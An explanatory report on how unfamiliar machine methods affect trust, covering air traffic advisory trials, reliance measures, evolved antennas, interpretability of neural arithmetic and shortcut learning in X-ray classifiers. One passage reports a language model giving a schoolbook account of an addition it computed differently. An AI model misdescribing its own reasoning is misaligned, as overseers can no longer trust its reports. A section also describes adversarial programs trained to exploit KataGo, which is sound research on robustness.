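# How far unfamiliar machine solution methods undermine human trust in AI outputs

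## What is an unfamiliar solution method, and how is trust in its answers measured?

Machines often reach sound answers by methods that the people who must act on those answers would not have used. For example, a program that keeps aircraft apart may minimise fuel and track length, while a human controller uses rules of thumb, so the two can give different instructions for the same traffic. Research on trust in such answers belongs mostly to human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. Researchers in this field study whether people trust an answer less because of how a machine found it, and whether that lower trust is justified.

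In one example from air traffic control, two aircraft of the same type are flying at the same height and speed on courses that cross at a right angle, and they will collide unless someone intervenes. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis on automated advice for controllers, describes four ways to separate them using only turns. The controller can turn the first aircraft behind the second, or the second behind the first. Controllers often say they prefer this kind of turn because they can give the instruction once and stop watching. She can also turn both aircraft a little, which splits the detour between them, or turn one across in front of the other. Westin acknowledges that this last option may look unreasonable, since it adds miles and probably monitoring. If a computer proposes it, the aircraft will still pass with the required distance between them (typically five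 nautical miles), but the controller would have chosen a different solution.

### Unfamiliar, opaque and wrong

The turn is the solution, meaning the answer, plan or action that a system proposes. The method is the procedure or reasoning the system used to reach it. A solution that a machine proposes to an operator, who may accept, change or reject it, is called an advisory. The controller sees the advisory on her screen but has to guess at the method.

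Westin includes that guess in his central term, strategic conformance, which is the degree to which a machine's solution and its apparent underlying operations match those of the operator. The word "apparent" matters because different methods can produce the same solution. A controller may turn the slower of two aircraft behind the other because it is slower. An optimising program may choose the same heading by minimising deviation from the flight path, without any rule about slower aircraft. The controller would probably assume, wrongly, that the program had reasoned as she did.

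An unfamiliar method is one that differs from those the person judging it would use or recognise, so the same method can be familiar to one operator and unfamiliar to another. Westin recounts that in small trials of an earlier European advisory tool, the Controller Resolution Assistant, controllers from Lisbon preferred to resolve conflicts by moving aircraft sideways, while controllers from Malmö preferred to change their height. An advisory to climb might therefore seem unfamiliar to a controller in Lisbon but not to one in Malmö.

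An opaque method is one whose steps the person cannot inspect or follow, whereas an unfamiliar method is one the person would not have used. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016) treats these as separate reasons a controller may reject advice. Either can occur without the other. If the display shows the separation that an unusual turn aims for and the detour it saves, the controller can follow the reasoning and still not share it. A method can also be opaque but give familiar advice. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes a neural network that learned from images of a traffic display showing one person's past solutions. Its advice imitates that person's habits, but the person could not follow any step of the computation.

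Strictly speaking, the network's method is also unfamiliar, since nobody resolves a conflict by filtering pixels, but nothing on the screen shows this. An experimenter who wants to expose people to an unfamiliar method has to make it visible, either through an unexpected solution or through an account of the reasoning. These two treatments may have different effects.

Neither property makes an answer wrong. In the crossing case, an advisory is wrong if it leaves the aircraft too close together. Even a fully explained advisory that recommends the turn a controller prefers can do that if it was calculated from a bad speed estimate.

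*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) was written for MAHALO, a European project that tested machine-learning advisories with working controllers. It arranges familiarity and opacity in a two-by-two table. One axis is conformance, and the other is transparency, which means how much a system shows of the reasons or working behind its solution.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
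|---|---|---|
| **Low conformance** | "Stupid AI": it does something strange, and the controller does not understand why | "Peculiar AI": it does something strange, but she understands why |
| **High conformance** | "Confusing AI": it does the right thing, but she does not understand why | "Perfect AI": it does the right thing, and she understands why |

The labels are half joking, but in the bottom row "the right thing" just means what the controller would have done. The turn in the opening case, offered without comment, falls in the "stupid" cell even though nothing is wrong with it. A dangerous turn would count as "perfect" if it matched the controller's habits and came with a clear diagram. The table describes how a system seems to an operator, so it would need a third axis to show whether the system is correct.

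With that reservation, it is a useful frame for interpreting experiments. Comparing "stupid" with "confusing" varies familiarity and holds transparency fixed, and comparing "stupid" with "peculiar" does the reverse. Comparing "perfect" with "stupid" varies both, so nobody can tell from the result which difference people minded.

### What trust is, and what it rests on

Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which supplied much of the field's vocabulary, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A person who trusts a system is willing to depend on it when something is at stake. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system's output. Acceptance is narrower still and means adopting one particular machine solution, whether or not it is correct.

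Lee and See distinguish attitude from behaviour because many other factors can affect whether people act on their trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People can also use systems they distrust. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who thought well of their teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. The same students distrusted AI systems but used them heavily, partly because nobody would see them ask. Eight interviews are enough to show that this happens, but too few to show how often.

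Trust can also be too high or too low for the machine. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They contrast this with paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit these could have brought. Calibrated trust is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. An air traffic controller may have the right amount of confidence in an adviser on average, but trust it too little with simple crossings and too much in crowded airspace. Lee and See would say that her trust lacks specificity, meaning that it does not reflect how reliability differs between functions or changes over time.

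They distinguish three kinds of information that trust rests on. Performance is what the automation does, including its reliability, predictability and record. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

An unfamiliar method first affects trust based on process. On this account, operators tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and if these seem capable of achieving the operators' goals, and an unfamiliar method may fail either test. It can also affect the other bases of trust, because people infer one basis from another. A controller who thinks the method is unsound may expect poor results before she has seen any. She may also infer a different purpose from an unusual turn. Westin notes that conflict-solving algorithms typically optimize for goals such as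 minimum fuel burn, while controllers look for robust solutions that keep their own workload down, so she could reasonably suspect that the machine is optimizing for something else. Inference can also increase trust, as when a long record of good results leads people to believe that the process must be sound.

Lee and See add that trust tends to be robust when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one. If so, an operator who cannot understand a machine's method and knows little of its designers' intentions can base her trust only on its record, and that trust could collapse after a few bad answers.

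### Why acceptance is a poor measure

The easiest measure to record in a trial is how often people accept the machine's answers. For a machine that is right in 80 of 100 cases, under-reliance is the share of the 80 right answers that an operator rejects, and over-reliance is the share of the 20 wrong answers that the operator accepts.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
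|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 60 | 10 | 70 | 20/80 = 25% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Operator B | 68 | 2 | 70 | 12/80 = 15% | 2/20 = 10% |

Operators A and B have identical acceptance rates. Someone who picked 70 answers at random would on average accept 56 right ones and 14 wrong ones, for an under-reliance of 30% and an over-reliance of 70%. Operator A's results are closer to these than to operator B's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, conclude from a review of 22 experiments that agreement with a machine does not show whether the person was initially right or wrong, or how the advice affected her answer. They want researchers to measure appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference.

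The two errors need not carry equal weight. Suppose operator C accepts 50 right answers and no wrong ones. She makes 30 errors to operator B's 14, all refusals of right answers. But if following a wrong answer does more than nine times the harm of refusing a right one, C is the safer colleague, despite having the lowest acceptance rate of the three. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues for unequal weights in community health work. A health worker who rejects a correct answer can still rely on her training and her supervisors, but one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. Refusing is riskier for a controller, because the conflict remains and she has less time to solve it.

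This count can also overstate reliance. Operator A may have reached many of those 60 right answers on her own and accepted the machine's answers because they matched hers. To account for this, researchers can ask people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that then count. A person who started right and receives wrong advice either keeps her answer or adopts the wrong one, and a person who started wrong and receives right advice either switches to the right answer or keeps her wrong one. Cases in which the person and the machine agreed from the start are excluded.

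A machine that solves problems as its operator does will agree with her more often, so she will accept more of its advice even if she pays no attention to its method. Recording her own answer before showing her the advice would help separate agreement from trust, but this is awkward in the settings where unfamiliar advice matters most. Westin points out that an advisory is redundant in practice if it arrives after the controller has decided, so his experiments aimed to give it before.

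Published error rates also depend on the denominator. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found under-reliance in 3.9% of the opportunities for help and over-reliance in 1.7% of the cases where the humans had started out right. The 1.7% is not comparable with operator B's 10%, which is a share of the machine's wrong answers. Rates can also be much higher in particular situations than on average. When one AI confirmed a team's incorrect answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%.

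### Questionnaires, hypothetical choices and observed behaviour

Questionnaires are the most direct measure of trust as an attitude, because people report their own trust. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, covers the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form of it. Scores on both changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short form predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. A questionnaire can also include separate questions about a system's method and its results. However, it cannot show whether people's trust is well judged, or even whether they act on it. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018), a survey of ways to influence trust in machines, cites an experiment in which feedback on a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust without a matching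 change in their behaviour.

Another approach is to describe two systems and ask people which one they would rather have, such as a diagnostic program that reasons as a doctor does and an equally accurate one that does not. Hypothetical choices are good at isolating a preference about method because the description can hold accuracy fixed, which is rarely possible with real machines. However, participants may not believe the stated accuracy, and they lose nothing by being fussy. People's reports of their own habits have similar limits. The students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed gave comparative judgments and stated preferences, so the finding about their heavy use of AI is based on what they reported.

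Researchers can measure behaviour in more detail than whether a person accepts or rejects advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two common finer measures. Switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the machine's. Weight of advice is how far they move towards the machine's answer. For example, a controller who planned a 10-degree turn, was advised to turn 30 degrees and ordered 20 has moved halfway, for a weight of 0.5. The MAHALO researchers used their own scale, on which a controller could accept an advisory, adjust its heading slightly, reverse the direction of the turn, change to a different type of instruction or (at one of the two sites) reject it outright. They also timed her response and asked how far she agreed, whether she understood the advice, and whether the system had solved the conflict as she would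 have. Ratings are worth collecting as well as actions, since Westin had found that controllers occasionally rejected advisories they agreed with or accepted ones they disagreed with.

Behaviour shows whether people rely on a machine's answer but not why, since an operator may accept it out of trust or haste. The errors the machine makes during the trial also limit what behaviour can reveal. Westin told his controllers, truthfully, that every advisory was safe, so that differences in trust would not affect their decisions. This was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of conformance, but it meant that no controller could follow a dangerous answer, and those who rejected a safe one replaced it with something that also kept the aircraft apart. The data therefore could not show over-reliance, and could show under-reliance only where it did no harm. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis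 reviewed do count errors of reliance, but 20 of the 22 used novices.

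## How do machine methods differ from human ones, and when is the difference a warning?

Whether people are right to distrust an unfamiliar method depends on how such methods arise and where they fail. In parcel delivery, for example, a planner can route a van by always sending it to the nearest customer not yet visited. *A Conceptual Framework for Establishing Trust in Real World Intelligent Systems* (Guckert, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2021) notes that every step of this nearest-neighbour rule is easy to explain, because customer B follows customer A only when B was the closest one left. It also notes that the same simplicity makes the routes poor.

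Suppose four customers live along one straight road, 1 km east of the depot, 2 km west, 5 km east and 10 km west. The rule visits them in that order, so the van keeps doubling back and has covered 36 km by the time it returns to the depot. A driver who finished the east side before starting on the west would cover 30 km.

### Methods that nobody designed

Guckert and colleagues describe a program that searches for better delivery plans by imitating evolution. A van can deliver parcels directly or leave them at small depots for couriers to deliver on foot, by bicycle or by electric vehicle. The program builds one long van route with the nearest-neighbour rule, then evolves lists of changes to it. One change might move the customers at positions 5, 6 and 7 from the van's route to a walking courier.

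The search repeats a short cycle. The program copies the list of changes from an existing plan, or mixes the lists from two, and then adds, deletes or alters a change at random. It calculates the new plan's cost and assigns the plan to one of 160,000 slots based on number of couriers, emissions, distance and delivery time, each on a scale of 20 levels. It keeps the new plan if the slot is empty or if the plan is cheaper than the one already there, and it uses the plans it keeps to make later ones. In one slot that the researchers followed, the cost score fell from 977 to 874 over twelve updates.

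The program logged every update, but not the kind of reason a planner would want. At the last update in that slot, emissions and distance fell slightly and delivery time rose. Guckert and colleagues could only guess that one delivery run had switched to a cleaner, slower courier. If a planner asks why a cyclist serves a certain street, the true answer is that the change came up by chance and the plans containing it scored better.

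Machine learning works differently, but people design just as little of the method. A neural network is a large calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights. The network produces an answer to an example, and the training program compares it with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions the network can do the task, using whatever arrangement of weights happened to lower the error.

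In both cases, people choose the score, the examples or simulator, and the form a candidate can take. The resulting method is whatever scores well. Neither process favours methods people would recognise or accounts for anything the score leaves out.

### When the planner and the program disagree

Guckert and colleagues imagine an experienced planner who believes that a van passing a customer should always deliver there and then. The program proposes a very good plan in which the van drives past. They expect her to reject it, because she cannot follow how the program works and because the plan contradicts her idea of a good one. More generally, they list four things that can happen when a program's judgment of a solution conflicts with the user's expectations:

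- She finds another plan in the program's collection that meets her requirements.
- She studies the proposed plan, accepts it and revises her expectations.
- Developers change the program's score so that it matches her expectations better.
- She refuses the plan, and her trust in the system breaks down.

Guckert and colleagues consider finding another plan the most desirable outcome, and it is certainly the least painful, but it leaves open who was right. The planner should revise her expectations if the van drives past a customer because a cyclist can serve that customer more cheaply in the afternoon. But if the customer's shop closes at noon and the score ignores opening hours, the developers should revise the score. The planner's screen looks the same in both cases. The list of outcomes is a conceptual framework that they did not test on planners, so it does not show how often each outcome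 occurs.

They also suggest that planners write down their expectations as patterns, so that software can report what share of those expectations each plan meets. They call this share a confidence factor, but it measures strategic conformance, and a bad plan could meet every expectation. They are wary of adding it to the score because the search might then settle on the user's prejudices.

### An antenna that no engineer would have drawn

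In March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission with an antenna that a program by Linden, Hornby and colleagues had evolved. The program represented each antenna as a series of instructions to extend a wire by a certain length or turn it by a certain angle about one of three axes. A simulator calculated how each shape would perform. Designs scored worse if signal bounced back at the connector or if transmission was weak at the angles the mission needed. *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hornby, Globus and colleagues, 2006), by the same team, describes an organic-looking structure that expert designers would be unlikely to produce.

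The evolved antenna worked well. The mission's managers had already hired a contractor to design an antenna by conventional means, so Linden and colleagues could compare the two designs on a mock-up of the satellite, which carries two antennas. Efficiency was 38% with two conventional antennas, 80% with one of each kind, and 93% with two evolved ones. The evolved design also took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the conventional one.

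People still contributed a good deal of knowledge, mostly through the score and the limits on the search. The first evolved design had four identical arms. When the mission moved to a lower orbit, that symmetry became unacceptable because it left a blind spot directly overhead, so the team restricted the search to a single arm. They ruled out branching wires, which had proved hard to build precisely, and penalized uneven transmission around the antenna because the satellite spins about 40 times a minute. They had a new design within a month of the change in orbit. Guckert and colleagues propose adding knowledge to the search in this way when a planner knows something the score omits.

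Nobody had to explain the bends in the wire, because an antenna's performance comes down to a few physical quantities that NASA could measure directly in a test chamber. Those measurements were also independent of the simulator that had guided the search. Later projects do not always have an independent check at first. *Evolving Antennas for Ultra-High Energy Neutrino Detection* (2021) used a similar approach to design antennas for a particle detector, with 50 candidates in each of 15 generations. It scored them by feeding a simulation of the antenna into a simulation of the neutrinos. The scores improved, but an error in either simulator would also have influenced the search, and only a built antenna could reveal it.

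### Addition by turning a circle

Arithmetic inside neural networks is stranger than the antenna, because people already have a good method and the networks learn a different one. The clearest case is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 gives 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add on a 113-hour clock, where 70 + 60 gives 17, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first the network memorised these pairs and failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. The researchers then examined its weights to find out what it had learned.

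The network uses trigonometry, in four steps:

1. It turns each number into an angle and stores the angle's sine and cosine, which amounts to a point on a circle. The angle for a number *a* is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets how fast the point goes round.
2. It combines the two points with the school identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*). This gives the point reached by turning through both angles.
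3. For every possible answer *c* from 0 to 112, it turns back by the angle for *c*, which gives cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.
4. It repeats this for several values of *k*, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

The last step is necessary because a single circle separates some answers poorly. For 70 + 60 with *k* = 14, the right answer, 17, scores 1, but 25 scores 0.998. The network relied on five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 scores about 1.4.

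Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the network's calculation. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to the level of guessing, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. The method is unfamiliar, but after a great deal of work researchers now understand it. The network's answers are also easy to check without understanding the method, since a computer can try all 12,769 pairs.

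Later researchers asked whether this method was an accident. Some found networks that seemed to average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. They called this the "pizza" method and the original the "clock". McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both carry out one more abstract procedure, in which groups of neurons each narrow down the possible answers until the right one stands out. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found the trigonometric pattern in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, so a method that looks bizarre to people is apparently the ordinary one for this kind of network.

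Language models, which learn from text to predict the next word, do something similar with ordinary sums. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that one part of the calculation approximates the size of the answer while another works out exact remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, concluded that three mid-sized models use a form of the clock method, although they traced it in detail in only one. The models' accuracy on the same 10,000 sums was 77.2%, 80.5% and 98.0%, so the method a network uses is a poor guide to how well it carries that method out. Researchers also disagree about whether this is a single method, since some describe arithmetic in language models as a collection of separate rules of thumb.

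### A familiar account of an unfamiliar method

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Researchers traced parallel calculations inside the model. One produces a rough estimate of the answer, near 92. Another works out only the last digit, which must be 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9, and combining the two results gives 95.

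When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but learned to do sums directly, without such a guide. An evolved antenna looks odd, but here the user sees no sign that the method is unfamiliar. The answer is right and the explanation is the one she would have given, so this would pass for "perfect AI" in the MAHALO project's table.

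Anthropic acknowledges that its tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, may introduce artefacts, and takes hours of human effort even for a short prompt. One traced example also cannot show how often models misdescribe their methods. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) explores whether training can make such descriptions more accurate.

The steps a model writes out before it answers are different from an explanation it gives afterwards. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared three successive versions of one open model on sums of up to six digits. The final version was 6.2 percentage points more accurate when it wrote out its steps first. Its steps also helped the two earlier versions more than their own steps did, so the written text itself contributed to the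 accuracy.

Dalton also looked for carrying inside the model and could read from its internal activity whether a column had a carry. Dalton then altered that activity to make the model continue as though the carry had changed. The more successful of two techniques produced the predicted answer in only 12.5% of 64 test cases for the final version. Perhaps the model does not use carries as a pupil would, or perhaps the technique changed the wrong thing. Either way, finding a familiar quantity inside a machine is weak evidence that the machine uses it as people do.

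The difference between methods matters once the numbers being added get longer. A person who knows how to carry can add numbers of any length. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) reports that a small language model trained on arithmetic did not extend its method in this way, and its accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than those in its training data. A user who believed an explanation that the model carried the 1 would have had no reason to expect this.

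### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Medical image classifiers provide the best-documented cases of methods that looked sound but were not. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where many patients were too ill to leave the ward for their X-ray, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

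Accuracy here is the chance that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on the Indiana images. Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The higher figure came from comparing patients across hospitals, where knowing which hospital an image is from helps. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861.

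The researchers trained another network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right. Removing the markers would not have solved the problem, since most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To find out whether networks exploit this information, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with the same size and overall rate of pneumonia, but divided the cases differently between the two hospitals.

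| Pneumonia rate in training images | Score on new images from the same hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 5%, NIH 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai 1%, NIH 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| Mount Sinai 0.1%, NIH 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital of origin predicted the disease, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it tended to do elsewhere. A developer with images from only the first two hospitals would have seen only improvement. The Indiana scores are imprecise, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a clue.

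Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its examples instead of the evidence a doctor would look for. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network can learn to detect the tube, and would then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Individual correct answers can also depend on shortcuts. Guckert and colleagues show a heart trace in which a network correctly detected damaged muscle, but a map of what influenced the network showed that it was also responding to a pattern caused by the patient's breathing.

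The same problem appeared in COVID-19 detection. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) found that networks detected the disease accurately in X-rays from sources they had trained on but poorly in X-rays from new sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee traced similar failures to confounding features, which, according to *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, included text markers and image borders.

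### Attempts at repair

The problem persists in larger and newer models. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adds one disease to a real chest X-ray and leaves the rest of the anatomy largely unchanged. They gave the edited images to existing classifiers, including large models trained on many datasets. A classifier that looks for each disease separately should respond only to the added disease, but every model they tested also raised its estimates for others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predictions for hernia. The models seem to have learned partly that sick people often have several diseases at once.

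The editing tool sometimes changes more than intended, which weakens this evidence somewhat. Radiologists found an enlarged heart in 92% of the images meant to show added fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those meant to show one of the other diseases. Some of the extra predictions of heart enlargement were therefore correct, but this cannot account for the hernias.

Cooke and colleagues then trained a new classifier on real and edited images together. In their internal tests, it scored 3% to 19% higher than a model trained on the same real images alone. In external tests, it scored 1% to 11% higher for five of the six diseases. Some of these gains started from low scores. On one external dataset, the pneumonia score rose from 0.525 to 0.549, which is still close to guessing. Because each edited image gained only one disease, the classifier also learned a new bias, underestimating a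 second disease when one was already present.

*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* describes training a network to base its decision on relevant regions of the image. In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) both find and remove shortcuts, and note that this often requires a lot of labelling by medical experts. Both approaches depend on somebody suspecting the right shortcut. Zech and colleagues' networks could tell emergency patients from ward patients without error, and the researchers worked out why only after looking through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one manufacturer's machines stored images with black and white reversed.

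### Superhuman programs with an amateur's blind spot

Even a system that is far better than any person at a task can fail in a way that a person would not. KataGo, a freely available program, plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained a second program solely to beat it. They later raised that program's win rate to more than 97% against KataGo at superhuman settings.

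The attacking program played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. Its most effective trick was to let KataGo form a large ring of connected stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. Human players see that such a ring is in danger, but KataGo kept rating its position as winning until it was too late to save the stones. The trick was simple enough for a strong amateur to learn and use against KataGo without a computer's help.

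KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 several of the same researchers tested three defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. KataGo had an excellent record against people and other programs, but none of those opponents had been looking for this weakness.

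### How much of a warning is strangeness?

Surprise is often only weak evidence that a solution is bad. Suppose 90 of a program's 100 delivery plans are sound, and a planner is surprised by 30% of the sound plans and 60% of the unsound ones. She will be surprised by 33 plans, 27 of them sound. A surprising plan therefore has an 18% chance of being unsound, compared with 10% for all plans. That may justify a closer look, but if she rejects every surprising plan, she will lose more than four sound plans for each unsound one she avoids.

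Surprise is also no help in catching failures that produce ordinary-looking answers. A doctor who reads "pneumonia: likely" beside an X-ray cannot see that the hospital's equipment influenced the network. The antenna looked wrong to experts but worked, while the X-ray classifiers gave the kind of answer people expected. The important difference was that NASA tested the antenna for the performance it needed in orbit, whereas early tests of the X-ray classifiers used new patients from the hospitals that had supplied the training data. In those hospitals, a classifier could score as well by using a shortcut as by detecting disease.

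A better reason to be wary of an unfamiliar method is that it makes failures harder to predict. People can usually judge a colleague from a limited number of cases because they know roughly how the colleague works. A radiologist may miss a faint shadow, but nobody expects her reading to change if the X-ray comes from a different manufacturer's machine. A pupil who adds by carrying will make more slips in a long sum, probably at the carries. A Go master may misjudge a subtle position but will notice when an amateur is surrounding a large group. In each case, observers can use what they find difficult as a fair guide to what the person being judged will find difficult.

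That guide fails for the machines in these examples. Their errors depended on the source of an image, the number of digits in a sum or the shape of a group of stones, none of which makes the task much harder for a person. None of these studies had people predict where a system would fail, so this is an inference from the failures. If it is right, a run of good answers from an unfamiliar method should reassure people less about a new kind of case than the same run from a colleague would.

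Unfamiliar methods may have warning signs of their own. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites work by Štefánik and colleagues, who could predict the accuracy of a model's arithmetic from how closely its internal representation of the answer followed a sine wave. But a user sees only the answer and would need special tools to detect this sign. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of shortcut learning, describes the more practical check of comparing a model's performance across subgroups of its data. This can reveal a failure even if nobody understands the method, provided somebody has thought of the right subgroup.

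## Do air traffic controllers turn down solutions unlike their own?

Guckert and colleagues' example of a planner rejecting a good delivery route was hypothetical, but air traffic controllers have faced the same kind of choice in simulators, with seconds to decide whether to accept advice that differed from what they would have done. The main evidence comes from the European project MUFASA, a small follow-up, and MAHALO, the later project that produced the table of "stupid" and "perfect" AI. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn worked on all three, so most of the evidence comes from one group of researchers using similar methods.

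### How a controller resolves a conflict

To resolve a conflict between two aircraft, a controller chooses which one to move, whether to change its heading, speed or height, in which direction, how soon, and how much space to leave beyond the required five nautical miles.

The last two choices affect each other. Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same speed, each 40 miles from the point where their paths cross at a right angle. If one of them turns just over 10 degrees, it will pass 5 miles behind the other, and a 20-degree turn increases that to almost 10 miles. If the controller waits until both aircraft are 20 miles from the crossing, she needs a turn of just over 20 degrees to get even 5 miles. A wider margin adds distance and burns more fuel, but she doesn't have to watch it as closely and can attend to something else. Either margin can be safe, and controllers differ in which they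 prefer.

MUFASA's controllers worked with an experimental display called the Solution Space Diagram. When a controller selected an aircraft, the display showed a ring around it and coloured the headings that would lead to a conflict, red if the conflict was less than two minutes away and yellow if it was two to five minutes away. The controller resolved the conflict by dragging the aircraft's heading line to a clear part of the ring. Advice on heading appeared as an orange line on the same ring.

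### Advice copied from the controller herself

Earlier projects had tried to build advisory systems that solve conflicts as controllers do, but nobody could guarantee that the machine's solutions matched a particular person's. MUFASA avoided this problem by using no algorithm. The researchers recorded how controllers solved a set of conflicts, then showed them those solutions as if they came from an automated system.

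Westin gives the details in his thesis. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part, with an average of two and a half years' experience. Three were still finishing their training, and one worked in a tower. In the first week, each controller handled sixteen two-minute scenarios without advice. The researchers had made four versions of each of four scenarios by rotating the map and renaming the entry and exit points. Each scenario contained one planned conflict among other traffic.

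In the fourth week, the controllers received advice on the same conflicts they had solved before. Half the advisories were conformal, meaning they repeated the controller's own earlier solution. The other half repeated a colleague's solution to the same conflict, which moved the other aircraft, used a different type of instruction or turned the aircraft in a different direction. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory, and if they rejected it they could solve the conflict their own way. They said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

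The design is clever because both kinds of advice came from controllers, solved the conflict, and appeared on the same display under the same label. If controllers accepted one kind more often, the likely reason is that it matched their own habits. But the design limits what we can conclude from the result. MUFASA tested only mildly different solutions, since somebody at the same centre had used the "unfamiliar" ones a few weeks earlier. Controllers also had to guess at the method, because they saw no account of the reasoning behind these solutions.

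| | Controller's own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.234 | −0.234 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. In the first published account, *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (2013), Westin, Borst and Hilburn concluded that strategic conformance was "a potentially important construct".

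Controllers rejected about 43% of a colleague's solutions, but they also rejected 25% of their own. If they reject 25% of advice whatever the solution, the difference in solution explains about 18 of those 43 percentage points, which is less than half.

Controllers rejected about a quarter of their own solutions, though sources differ slightly on the number. TU Delft's project page *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* gives 61 of 256, or 23.8%, while Westin's thesis gives 64, or 25%. The thesis reports 512 advisories in total, twice the 256 expected from sixteen controllers with sixteen scenarios each, so presumably each controller went through the set twice.

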